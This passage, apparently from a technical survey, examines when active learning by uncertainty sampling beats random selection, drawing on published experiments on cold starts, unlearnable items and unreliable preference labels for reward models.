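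The gains were generally larger on unbalanced data, which makes sense if random samples contain few examples of the rare classes. Munjal and colleagues found no consistent benefit on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. But they describe unbalancing only the starting set, so the pool would still have held plenty of examples of every class for random selection to draw.

Mittal and colleagues also tested small labelling budgets. They added 250 labels per round on CIFAR-10, up to 2,000, and 500 per round on CIFAR-100, up to 4,000. No method consistently beat random selection. With ordinary training, only an ensemble did better than random selection, and only marginally. Mittal and colleagues speculate that selection makes the labelled set unrepresentative, and that this hurts more than the more interesting examples help.

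Good results on standard benchmarks may not carry over to a specialised task. Margin sampling has the best record on those benchmarks, but *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* reports that when Kholghi and colleagues compared seven methods on long environmental sound recordings, margin sampling was the only one that never beat the baseline. *nnActive* (2025) finds similarly narrow testing in research on three-dimensional medical scans.

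### Missing alternatives and missing costs

Anyone selecting from a pool already has many unlabelled items, and a model can learn from those directly. Semi-supervised learning does this, for example by training the model to give the same answer for two altered copies of an unlabelled image. It requires no extra labels, so a developer should know whether selection beats it or adds to it.

In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, semi-supervised learning with 5,000 randomly chosen labeled examples almost matched the accuracy that selection methods reached with 20,000 under ordinary training. Combining semi-supervised learning with the best selection method added 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the same combination struggled to match semi-supervised learning with random selection. When there were few labels, semi-supervised learning with random selection gave the best results.

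The results were similar for outlining objects in photographs, a task where labels cost more. With ordinary training, entropy selection scored about 1.1 points higher than random selection. Semi-supervised learning raised the random baseline by 4.1 points, and no selection method beat that higher baseline.

Semi-supervised learning does not always make selection redundant. Lüth and colleagues found that it raised the small-budget average for random selection on CIFAR-10 from 47% to 93%. But it brought no substantial improvement over ordinary training on MIO-TCD and ISIC-2019, where selection did help given enough labels. Researchers had developed the semi-supervised methods on the CIFAR images, so the CIFAR-10 results may overstate their benefit, just as testing on a single dataset can overstate the benefit of a selection method. Semi-supervised training also took about 80 times as long as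 ordinary training.

Papers often don't report how long selection takes. *The Speed-up Factor* (2026) surveyed 306 papers that evaluate selection methods. Of these, 241 compared their methods with random selection, but only 57 reported selection time. Slow selection can raise the computing bill, and reviewers may have to wait for the next batch. Gonsior and colleagues set their limit of five minutes per round on the informal assumption that reviewers will wait about as long as a coffee break.

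### Simulated reviewers and cleaned pools

Nearly all of these experiments are simulations on existing labelled datasets. Margatina and Aletras point out that such datasets differ from a real review queue in several ways, some of which favour uncertainty selection and others random selection.

Some comparisons probably understate the value of selecting by uncertainty. The creators of a dataset often filter it before publishing, so its items may be more alike than raw data. If every subset is much like every other, a random sample will do about as well as any. Other published datasets still contain duplicates, garbled text and wrong labels. Selecting by uncertainty tends to pick these items, and a simulation counts them fully against the review budget, whereas a real review team might notice and discard them. Margatina and Aletras cite work by Snijders and colleagues in which uncertainty-based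 methods failed on the full pool but beat random selection once the researchers had removed the outliers. Many benchmarks are also artificially balanced, so they lack the rare classes that selection might be good at finding.

Other differences make selection look better than it would be in practice. Researchers often draw the starting set so that it has the right proportion of each class, which requires knowing the labels in advance. The test data usually come from the same period as the pool, while real data change over time. Simulations also treat every item as equally quick to label, although items that are hard for a model are often hard for people. If selected items take reviewers 30% longer on average, a method that needs 20% fewer labels takes 4% more time overall (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

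Margatina and Aletras suspect that simulation understates the benefit of selection, but they offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it experimentally. The hypothesis is less convincing for preference comparisons. Dataset creators often collect several labels per item and drop the items on which reviewers disagree. In a preference dataset, this would remove many of the close calls that uncertainty sampling is most likely to select, and whose labels are least reliable. A simulation on the remaining comparisons would probably overstate the benefit. On the other hand, a real queue may contain a few serious failures among thousands of routine outputs, and results on a balanced benchmark give little evidence of whether selection would find them.

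### Checks for a fair comparison

A claim that selection beats random selection deserves confidence if the experiment meets these conditions:

1. The researchers tuned and regularised the random baseline as carefully as the new method, and its accuracy is close to the best published for the same data, network and number of labels.
2. There were enough runs to detect the claimed gain. For a gain as large as the run-to-run standard deviation, this means about 17 runs of each method, or about ten well-matched pairs. The paper reports the spread as well as the average.
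3. The budget includes every label used for tuning, and the researchers fixed all the settings before trying the method on at least one new dataset.
4. The tests cover several datasets, including unbalanced ones, with small and large starting sets and different batch sizes. The results show the whole learning curve, since a method can lead at one point and trail at another.
5. The comparison includes semi-supervised learning or pretraining on the pool, both with random labels and with selected ones.
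6. The costs include computing, engineering and the time that reviewers spend on each item, so that a reader can work out how many extra random labels the same money would buy.
7. The pool resembles the real queue, with its duplicates, unclear cases and disagreements left in.
8. In preference training, the result holds under more than one judge of the final model's responses, because changing the judge can change which method appears to win.

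## Too few labels at the start, and errors that selection never revisits

The first premise, that the current model's uncertainty estimates are already reliable, held in the threshold problem after only two labels, but it may not hold for a neural network trained on ten or fifty. The network may be uncertain about some items for no good reason and confidently wrong about others. More labels usually reduce the arbitrary uncertainty, but a confident error can last as long as selection does, because reviewers keep getting items the model is uncertain about instead.

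### Why early uncertainty is arbitrary

Suppose a simple reward model scores responses by a weighted sum of 1,000 features, and reviewers have labelled 50 comparisons. In general, infinitely many sets of weights fit all 50 labels. For almost any new comparison, some of those sets give response A a 0.99 probability of winning and others give it 0.01. Which set training produces depends partly on defaults such as the starting weights and the penalty on large weights, so these defaults also affect which comparisons get probabilities near 0.5. Researchers use the term "cold start" for this early stage, when the model has too few labels for its uncertainty to be informative.

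An arbitrary ranking can be worse than a random one. Items near the same arbitrary boundary often resemble one another, so a batch of them can represent the pool less well than a random batch would.

In *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning*, Zhao, Jiang and Chen (2024) tested seven common selection methods, including margin, entropy and BALD. They started with ten labelled CIFAR-10 images, added ten per round for 50 rounds, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With fewer than 100 labels, no method reliably beat random selection. Almost all still failed to beat it below 500 labels, or 1% of the pool. The experiment ended at about 510 labels, so it gives little evidence of how many labels these methods need to beat random selection. Mittal and colleagues saw no consistent advantage on the same dataset even with 2,000 labels.

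A percentage of the pool is also a poor guide for preference data, since a policy can generate any number of pairs. The number of labels relative to how hard the task is matters more.

### Typical items first, uncertain items later

Better uncertainty estimates might seem to be the remedy. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that they would not be enough, because a small budget should go to the opposite kind of item. Their argument divides the data into an easy region, which holds a share p of the items, and a hard region. A model learns each region separately, so its total error is

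error = p × E(m₁) + (1 − p) × E(αm₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of labels in the easy and hard regions, and E is a function that falls as labels accumulate. The factor α measures how much slower learning is in the hard region.

Their worked example uses E(m) = e^−m, p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. At the start, an extra label reduces the total error at a rate of 0.8 in the easy region and 0.02 in the hard one, so it does 40 times as much good in the easy region. That advantage shrinks as the easy region's error falls. If labels arrive in the proportions of a random sample, the two rates are equal when

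0.8e^(−0.8m) = 0.02e^(−0.02m), or m = ln(40) ÷ 0.78 ≈ 4.7

(The units of m are arbitrary, so this value is not a count of real labels.) By then, the error is about 2% in the easy region but still 91% in the hard one, so further labels should favour the hard region. The best strategy therefore switches from easy items to hard ones as the budget grows. The order reverses if easy items are rare enough. With α at 0.1, the extra labels should go to the hard region from the start if the easy region holds less than about 9% of the data.

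A model with few labels cannot reliably tell which items are easy, so Hacohen and colleagues' method, TypiClust, uses typical items instead, meaning those with many close neighbours. It first trains a network on the whole pool without labels to learn features that place similar images close together. It then divides the pool into as many clusters as there will be labelled items after the round. With ten existing labels and a batch of ten, that makes 20 clusters, at least ten of which contain no labelled item. From each of the ten largest clusters without a labelled item, it selects the image with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

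In tests that added about one to ten labels per class each round, TypiClust beat random selection by a wide margin on several image datasets. The uncertainty-based methods did no better than random selection, and some did worse. The largest gain came from combining TypiClust with semi-supervised learning, which reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten labelled images. The paper reports this as a 39.4% improvement over random selection.

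Part of that gain must come from covering more classes, since ten images drawn at random from ten equally common classes represent only about 6.5 classes on average. But TypiClust also beat a random baseline with the same number of images from every class, so the choice of image within a class matters too. When Hacohen and colleagues took the most typical images without clustering first, many were nearly identical, and accuracy was lower.

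They also tested whether uncertainty would work if a model could measure it well. They trained one network on every CIFAR-10 label and used its margins to select images for another network that started with ten labels. Choosing the most uncertain images did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. This suggests that ordinary uncertainty sampling does better early on partly because its poor estimates make it behave more like random selection. However, the fully trained network's margins show which images remain difficult after 50,000 labels, rather than what a network with ten labels has yet to learn. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against choosing hard images early than against choosing by the true uncertainty of a network with few labels.

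### Confident errors

Suppose a model predicts whether each answer in a pool of 1,000 is good or bad from its length alone. The 500 long answers are good, the 450 medium ones are bad, and the other 50 are very short but good, perhaps because they are correct one-word replies. The model uses the fewest length cut-offs that fit the labels, and its uncertainty falls with distance from the nearest cut-off.

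A random seed set of ten contains no very short answers about 60% of the time. In those cases, the model puts a single cut-off between the medium and long answers and predicts that everything below it is bad. The very short answers are furthest below the cut-off, so the model is more certain about them than about any medium answer, but it is wrong about all 50.

Uncertainty sampling now selects answers near the cut-off. Their labels shift the cut-off slightly but do not lower the model's confidence in its other predictions. Reviewers would have to label every medium answer before they saw a very short one, and until then accuracy would stay at about 95%. Random selection has about a 95% chance of finding a very short answer within 60 labels, and one such label is enough for the model to add a second cut-off.

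This example adapts an argument from Dasgupta and Hsu's *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (2008). The data form four groups on a line, with 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the items, and the model can use only one cut-off. If the seed set comes entirely from the two large groups, selection by uncertainty never picks items from one of the small groups. The model then settles on a cut-off with 5% error, although another has only 2.5%, and even infinitely many labels would not correct this. Dasgupta and Hsu call the cause sampling bias, because the labelled set resembles the pool less and less as selection continues.

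In preference training, such an error could also spread to more outputs. If a reward model confidently overrates one kind of response, training pushes the policy towards that kind, and a group that made up 5% of the outputs may become a much larger share. Uncertainty sampling would still not select these responses for review, because the reward model would be confident about them.

A learner can avoid the error by considering every rule that fits its labels, instead of only the best one. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes methods that request a label whenever two plausible rules label an item differently. In the length example, a rule with a second cut-off also fits the first ten labels but labels the very short answers differently from the simpler rule, so the learner would request labels for them. A large neural network has too many plausible settings to track, so practical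 methods use a small ensemble, whose members may all make the same mistake.

Dasgupta and Hsu propose clustering the pool first and drawing random items from within each cluster, taking fewer from clusters whose labels turn out to be nearly all the same. This would probably find the very short answers early, but it can still do worse than random selection. If two clusters are equally large, and 5% of the items in one have the minority label while the other is evenly split, the method takes ten times as many labels from the evenly split cluster. If no finer division of that cluster separates its labels, those labels are wasted, while a few more in the other cluster might have removed all its errors.

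### A proof that uncertainty finds rare items

*Provably Neural Active Learning Succeeds via Prioritizing Perplexing Samples* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In its mathematical model, each item contains noise and one of two features that reveal its label. One is strong and common, and the other is weak and appears in only a share p of the items. A two-layer network learns from a seed set, selects one batch of the items it is least confident about, and retrains from scratch on all the labels.

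The network learns mostly about the strong feature from the seed set. Bu and colleagues prove that uncertainty sampling therefore selects items with the weak feature, and that the retrained network has a small test error. With a random batch of the same size, the error remains at least 0.12 times the share of weak-feature items in the test data. Random selection needs roughly 1/p times as many labels to learn the weak feature. In a simulation with p at 0.2, a seed set of ten and a batch of 30, uncertainty sampling came close to the accuracy of a network trained on 200 labels, and random selection did poorly.

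The disagreement with Dasgupta and Hsu comes mainly from how unfamiliar items look to the model. In the main proof, the two features are at right angles, so a network that has learned only the strong one barely responds to the weak one and predicts a probability near 0.5. In the length example, the unfamiliar answers lie further along a scale that the model already uses, so the model extrapolates and becomes more confident. (Right angles are not strictly necessary, since Bu and colleagues prove a similar result for one arrangement without them.)

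Both situations could arise with a reward model. A response in a language missing from its training data might score near the middle. A fluent but false answer might look so much like good answers that the model gives it a high score with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling would then select the response in the unfamiliar language and miss the false answer.

The proof also requires a seed set large enough to contain the weak feature with high probability. For a group that makes up 5% of the pool, 59 random labels give a 95% chance of including at least one member. For a failure that affects one output in 1,000, a 95% chance requires about 3,000 labels, which could be the whole budget. The proof assumes that the labels contain no errors and that selection happens only once. Bu and colleagues add that random selection may be sufficient when all the features are about equally easy to learn,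 or when fine-tuning changes the task.

### Methods for every budget

If the right strategy depends on the budget, developers need to know whether their budget counts as small. Hacohen and colleagues don't explain how to tell. A later method, SelectAL, is meant to detect when to switch strategies, but it retrains the model many times and sets aside labels for validation. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland tried to reproduce SelectAL in *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) and got inconsistent estimates.

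Their own method, Uncertainty Herding or UHerding, changes strategy gradually. It treats each labelled item as covering similar items nearby, and weights every item in the pool by the model's uncertainty about it. At each step it selects the item that adds the most weighted coverage. Two automatic adjustments control the balance:

- **Calibration.** UHerding holds back some of the labelled items and rescales the model's probabilities to match its accuracy on them. A model with few labels is usually inaccurate, so this makes it almost equally uncertain about everything, and coverage decides the choice.
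- **Radius.** UHerding sets the distance that a labelled item covers to the smallest gap between any two labelled items. That gap shrinks as labels accumulate. Eventually each item covers little beyond itself, and uncertainty decides.

The table shows the average difference in accuracy from random selection, in points. MaxHerding is an earlier method that uses coverage alone. The ImageNet tests used fixed features from a pretrained network.

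| Method | CIFAR-10, small budget | CIFAR-10, large budget | CIFAR-100, small budget | CIFAR-100, large budget | ImageNet, small budget | ImageNet, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.4 | +2.5 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | −0.8 | +3.3 | −0.1 | +4.9 | −9.9 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −2.2 | +10.6 | −1.2 |
| UHerding | +5.5 | +3.0 | +5.5 | +2.1 | +11.2 | +2.0 |

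With small budgets on the two CIFAR datasets, margin sampling lost less than half a point, while UHerding gained about five, so the gain that margin sampling missed was much larger than its loss. With large budgets, UHerding led margin sampling by only about a point, which is hard to establish with the three to five runs that Bae and colleagues report for these networks. The small-budget gains are too large to dismiss on those grounds, and they agree with the TypiClust results. However, all of these tests used images, for which good features are available without labels. Coverage would help a reward model only if its features group responses that reviewers judge for similar reasons.

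### How much of a cold start pretraining leaves

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single score. The pretrained features already capture a lot about the text, but the new layer starts with random weights, so the model's first scores are arbitrary. In DPO, a response's score depends on how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. Before training, every comparison therefore has a predicted probability of exactly 0.5, and an uncertainty score based on those probabilities cannot rank the comparisons.

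Good features should shorten the cold start, and the image results suggest they do. On the two datasets that Bae and colleagues tested only with pretrained networks, margin sampling beat random selection by 1.0 and 1.8 points even with small budgets, but it lost by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the other three. Ghose and Nguyen's fine-tuned RoBERTa fits the same pattern, since it rarely did worse with selection than without it. But an easier start can also leave less to gain from selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* notes that simple baselines can be surprisingly competitive when the pretrained model is already strong.

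Language models can also supply some knowledge of preferences before anyone labels a comparison. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, asked a language model to describe a new user's likely trade-offs, such as how much money an hour saved is worth, and turned its answers into starting values for a choice model. Across seven datasets, accuracy before any observed choices was 5 to 40 percentage points higher than with uninformed starting values. The improvement in log-loss, which measures how good the predicted probabilities are, was equivalent to surveying about 6 to 40 users. These choices involved measurable trade-offs, and judgements of a response's honesty or helpfulness may be harder to describe in advance.

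Other researchers train a starting model on artificial labels. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) derives its first labels from the main patterns of variation in the data, and reports much better accuracy than standard active learning when real labels are few. *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026) trains on synthetic examples that are correct by construction before reviewers see any examples. The equivalent for a reward model might be pairs of responses in which a developer has deliberately made one worse.

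Little direct evidence shows how many real labels a reward model needs before its uncertainty becomes useful. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) starts its simulated control tasks with 64 random labels. In one maze task, starting with 400 instead slightly increased the total feedback needed, from 0.060% to 0.067% of the full amount, so 64 were apparently enough. This result may not carry over to human preferences over text, which are much more complex than a maze. The method also depends less on early uncertainty because it weights items by how likely the policy is to encounter them.

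Theory does not give a usable number of labels to start with. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, prove that selecting close comparisons can be efficient, but their algorithm first needs a warm-up set chosen without looking at any labels. The size of that set grows roughly with the square of the number of features, and for 1,000 features their formula gives more than a billion labels. The simpler version they recommend for practical use has no warm-up.

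Pretraining does not remove confident errors, and it can introduce them. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems by treating each model's most common answer as correct. Performance improved at first, then collapsed because training reinforced wrong majority answers. Excluding the wrong answers stabilised training. The researchers then supplied true answers for a limited share of the problems. Performance still collapsed when they chose those problems at random or by the spread of the model's answers. Choosing the problems on which the wrong answer distorted training most worked best, but this requires knowing the true answers in advance. As a practical substitute, they trained separate classifiers to predict those problems from the model's responses and internal features. With true answers for 20% of the problems, this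 method consistently beat training on majority answers alone.

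## Items that the model cannot learn

Once the model has enough labels to end the cold start, its uncertainty estimates may be accurate, but selecting by uncertainty can still fail if the model is most uncertain about items it will never learn. The second premise holds only if such items are too rare to matter.

Several kinds of item can break this premise. An isolated outlier, such as Settles's item on the boundary between two classes, resembles nothing else in the pool and wastes only one label. A mislabelled item can do more damage, because a model that fits the wrong label may make mistakes on similar items. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) found that the harm from such errors varied with the dataset, the budget and the measure of performance. Collective outliers are groups of similar items that a given model cannot learn, though no single item looks odd and the labels may be correct.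 For example, a model that cannot read text in images will not learn to answer questions about street signs, however many of those questions reviewers label.

Collective outliers can be numerous enough to use up a whole budget. They are also hard to avoid, because a method that skips isolated outliers by choosing items with many close neighbours can still choose collective outliers, which have close neighbours too. Random labels can also waste the budget. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) constructs a problem in which any uncertainty-based learner that cannot abstain keeps requesting labels that are purely random.

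### Failure in visual question answering

The best-known evidence comes from visual question answering, the task of answering a question about an image. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) compared random selection with seven other methods, using five models and four datasets. The seven were least confidence, entropy, a version of entropy that averages several runs of one network, BALD, and three versions of core-set selection, which picks items far from everything already labelled. The models ranged from logistic regression to LXMERT, a network pretrained on images and text. Two of the datasets had about 4,000 and 5,000 questions, with 20 possible answers. The others, VQA-2 and GQA, had about 400,000 and 900,000 questions, with 3,130 and 1,842 possible answers.

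No method reliably beat random selection, and some did worse. The one exception was least confidence, which had a slight advantage with one network on the two small datasets. That network's results also varied the most between training runs.

A cold start is an unlikely explanation, since even the smaller of the two seed sets reported for VQA-2 contained 40,000 labelled questions. With the larger seed set of 200,000, the selection methods did relatively better but still did not beat random selection. Labelling the other 200,000 questions raised accuracy by only about 2%, which left selection very little room to help and suggests that the models could not use much of the pool.

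### Mapping what a model learns

Karamcheti and colleagues looked for the cause with a Dataset Map, a tool from *Dataset Cartography* (2020). The map tracks a model's predictions for each training item over several passes through the data, called epochs. If p₁ to p_E are the probabilities that the model gives to the correct answer in each of E epochs, then

confidence = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e − confidence)²]

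The invented items below show the main patterns.

| Item | Probability of the correct answer | Confidence | Variability | Confidence × variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 1.00, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Learned quickly | 0.70, 0.90, 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.099 |
| Learned and forgotten | 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.110 |
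| Never learned | 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

In the visual question-answering data, 25% to 30% of items had low confidence and low variability, like the last row. *Dataset Cartography* had linked this pattern to labelling errors, but such errors were too rare here to account for so many items. Karamcheti and colleagues inspected a random sample of 100 and sorted them all into recognisable groups. In VQA-2, the questions required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of the symbol on a car's bonnet, or the ability to read text in the image. In GQA, they required several steps of reasoning or had more than one valid answer. Models that read text in photographs are now common, so some of these questions are now learnable.

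The map also shows that in the early rounds, the selection methods took a large share of the items with confidence below 0.25, and moved on to easier items only as the hard ones ran out. Random selection took hard and easy items in proportion to their numbers, so after the same number of labels the model had more examples it could learn from.

### Removing the unlearnable items

Karamcheti and colleagues then removed 10%, 25% or 50% of the pool, starting with the items that had the lowest product of confidence and variability, and reran the selection methods. With half the pool removed, the methods became up to two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25%, and smaller still at 10%.

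This pattern is good evidence that the unlearnable items were responsible, although the filter was imprecise. If 25% to 30% of the pool was unlearnable, those items made up at most 60% of the half that the filter removed. The product is also small for items that a model gets right from the start, so the filter may have removed some of the easiest items. Removing them probably doesn't explain the result, because uncertainty-based selection would have skipped them anyway and random selection would not.

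However, nobody could use this filter to save labels, because building the map requires the correct answer to every item in the pool. Karamcheti and colleagues present the filter as a way to diagnose the failure.

Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023) ran a similar test on text in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their pool combined 20,000 items from each of the datasets SNLI, ANLI and WANLI. They started with 500 labels and stopped at 4,000, and also tested the models on MNLI, which was not in the pool. They then repeated the experiment, leaving out the 25% of items with the lowest products. The table shows the difference from random selection in points of accuracy, averaged over five runs.

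| Test data | Entropy, full pool | Entropy, filtered pool | BALD, full pool | BALD, filtered pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| ANLI | +0.5 | +0.8 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| WANLI | −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| MNLI | +1.2 | +3.6 | −0.1 | +1.6 |

Filtering helped in seven of the eight comparisons, but mostly by turning losses into ties. Only one lead in the filtered pool, 3.6 points on MNLI, clearly exceeds the variation between runs.

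The order of selection also differed from that in visual question answering, where the unlearnable items came first. Entropy and BALD picked mostly easy items at first and harder ones later. Snijders and colleagues suggest that a model with few labels cannot yet tell which items are difficult. Their seed set of 500 fits that explanation, since it was far smaller than the 40,000 used for VQA-2. If they are right, better uncertainty estimates could make this problem worse, because these methods would pick the unlearnable items sooner.

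Difficult items are sometimes useful. When Snijders and colleagues trained on medium and hard items, accuracy on ANLI, the hardest test, was 39.1%, compared with 36.9% for easy and medium items. But when they trained only on the two hardest of their four groups, accuracy on SNLI fell to 34%, about what guessing would achieve with three labels. A filter therefore has to separate hard items from those the model cannot learn.

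### Why disagreement and diversity do not help

BALD can favor items that the model cannot learn, although in theory it should resist them because it discounts uncertainty that the committee's members share. It measures how much a label would reveal about which member is right, which assumes that one of them is. If no member can read a street sign, they may all guess differently, and BALD scores this the same way as a disagreement that one more label would settle. The label shows which members guessed correctly on that sign, but they all guess again on the next one, so the score is just as high.

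Core-set selection fails for another reason. It selects collective outliers because they differ enough from the labelled items. According to Karamcheti and colleagues, it keeps selecting them even after a few have been labelled, because the model never learns a useful representation of them.

### Filters and other remedies

Some later methods try to recognise unlearnable items before reviewers label them. In *Smart Cuts*, Lan, Menzies and Xu (2025) did this for software that detects security flaws in code. They built a Dataset Map from one half of a labelled dataset and found 207 hard-to-learn items. A standard selection method then proposed 125 items per round from the other half, and a filter discarded the 25 most similar to those 207. Over ten rounds, the filter raised the average F1 score by 8% with uncertainty-based selection and by 33% with clustering-based selection.

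The filtered uncertainty score beat random selection by 62%, but most of that lead came from the score itself. The reported figures imply that without the filter it was already about 49% better than random. With other models and datasets, the filter's advantage over unfiltered selection was statistically significant in only four of eight comparisons. In an earlier test, removing the 207 items from the training data raised F1 from 0.485 to 0.588, but removing 207 random items also raised it, to 0.536. Discarding random data should not help, so the 0.485 baseline may have come from an unlucky run.

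The filter needs a large labelled sample from the same source, which many developers do not have. Zhang and Plank (2021), in *Cartography Active Learning*, avoid this by using the model's behaviour during training on a small seed set to decide which pool items to label. Their method was competitive with common selection methods on text classification. Karamcheti and colleagues proposed a similar method that redraws the map after every round and trains a classifier to separate learnable items from unlearnable ones.

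A simpler idea is to avoid the most uncertain items. *Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning* (2026), a study of software that reads sheet music, tests selecting items whose uncertainty is near the average or a quartile. The right level would depend on how much of the pool is unlearnable, which a developer usually won't know in advance.

Other methods deal with images that belong to none of the task's classes. *Deep Active Learning via Open-Set Recognition* (Mandivarapu, Camp and Estrada, 2020) describes a method that rejects images whose internal representation is too far from the average for every known class. The paper reports large gains on standard image sets, but it takes the results for competing methods from an earlier paper, so better training may explain part of the gains.

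In *Training Ensembles with Inliers and Outliers for Semi-supervised Active Learning*, Stojnić, Laskar and Tolias (2023) have reviewers label irrelevant images as a separate class. They tested pools in which 0% to 90% of the images were irrelevant. Combined with an ensemble and semi-supervised learning, the extra class made standard selection scores effective again, and filtering was often unnecessary. This is probably because a model can learn to recognise irrelevant images and is then no longer uncertain about them. The same approach might work for collective outliers, since a model may be able to recognise that a question requires reading a sign even if it cannot read the sign.

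### Comparisons that a reward model cannot learn

Reviewers sometimes have to check a fact or run code to tell which of two responses is better. Suppose two programs differ in their variable names and in whether a loop stops one step too early. A reviewer can run both and give a reliable label. A reward model that cannot work out what the code does can compare only the names, so it may predict a probability near 0.5 for this pair and every similar one, no matter how many labels it is trained on.

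If a pool of 10,000 comparisons contained 2,000 that the model cannot learn, uncertainty sampling with a budget of 2,000 labels could select only those. Random selection would pick about 400 of them and 1,600 others. This is an inference from results on other tasks, since neither Karamcheti and colleagues nor Snijders and colleagues tested a reward model.

The closest evidence comes from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models on up to 15 million comparisons based on votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Six of its tests used responses that were objectively right or wrong, including answers to coding, mathematics and science questions. With more training data, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not improve on any of the six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while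 the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. A small reward model may therefore be unable to learn from some comparisons that are useful to a large one.

Models of all three sizes did get better at spotting factual errors inserted into responses, so they can learn some factual comparisons. The training labels were forum votes, and small models might learn more from labels based on running code or checking facts.

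Developers could try to filter out pairs that are too difficult. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models learned preference pairs in much the same order in every run. They then used DPO to train on only the easiest half of one dataset, which raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9% for one model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for another. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a second dataset did not help, so mislabelling was probably not the main problem. In that dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. However, filtering lowered one model's score on a school mathematics test to 14.5%, from 30.4% with ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing difficult pairs and partly to answers in the wrong format.

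This filter would not remove the pairs of programs in the example above. It ranks pairs by the penalty −log P, which is 0.69 when the model gives each response a probability of 0.5. A higher penalty means the model favours the wrong response. The pairs it ranks as hardest are therefore confident errors, which uncertainty sampling tends to skip. Dataset Maps have the same limitation when there are only two labels. With thousands of possible answers, a model can give the correct one a probability of 0.1 and still be uncertain, but with only two, it must then give the wrong one 0.9. A comparison that the model cannot judge stays near 0.5, in the middle of the map.

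The distinction may partly explain why *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends almost the opposite, keeping the pairs where the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses differ least. Both methods rank pairs that reviewers have already labelled, so neither saves any labelling.

A developer who suspects that a group of comparisons is unlearnable can test this on a small random sample, for example by labeling 200 of them, training on 100 and measuring accuracy on the other 100. Guessing would score 60% or higher less than 3% of the time, so a score above 60% suggests the model is learning something. A score near 50% would be a reason to try automatic tests or a reward model that can run code before asking reviewers for more labels, though it would not prove that the group is unlearnable, because 100 training labels may be too few.

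## Close calls and unreliable labels

The predicted probability for a comparison can also stay near 0.5 because the two responses are about equally good. The model may then have little left to learn about the pair, and the label may depend on which reviewer sees it. If such pairs take up much of the budget, the third premise fails, because it requires the labels of uncertain items to be reliable.

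### How often reviewers agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several reviewers judged every pair of responses. It counted a pair as contested if reviewers preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Reviewers per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
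| Contested pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because HelpSteer2's reviewers scored each response separately and the preference is the difference between the scores.

In samples of contested pairs, response length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. More careful reviewers would probably still disagree about most of these pairs.

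Reviewers also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% for pairs they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% for those they had rated "slightly better". These percentages imply 34 of 46 and 17 of 29, so the difference could be chance. If each person has a fixed preference and reports it wrongly with probability e, independently each time, the two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Under this model, 68% agreement implies an error rate of 20%, with about 15% for the clear preferences and 29% for the slight ones.

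That fits the account in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), where the share of correct labels depends on the reviewer's ability and on how much the responses differ in quality. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives examples of both extremes, with one pair of summaries that received 11 votes each and another pair in which every vote went to the same summary.

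A reward model is uncertain about only some of the pairs that divide reviewers. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on the majority verdicts in MultiPref. It gave its favoured response an average probability of 0.79 when no reviewer opposed the majority, and 0.66 when most reviewers called the pair a tie. But it was about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Uncertainty sampling would therefore tend to select ties, where labels are nearly random, and miss many pairs on which reviewers hold strong opposing views.

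### What a close comparison teaches

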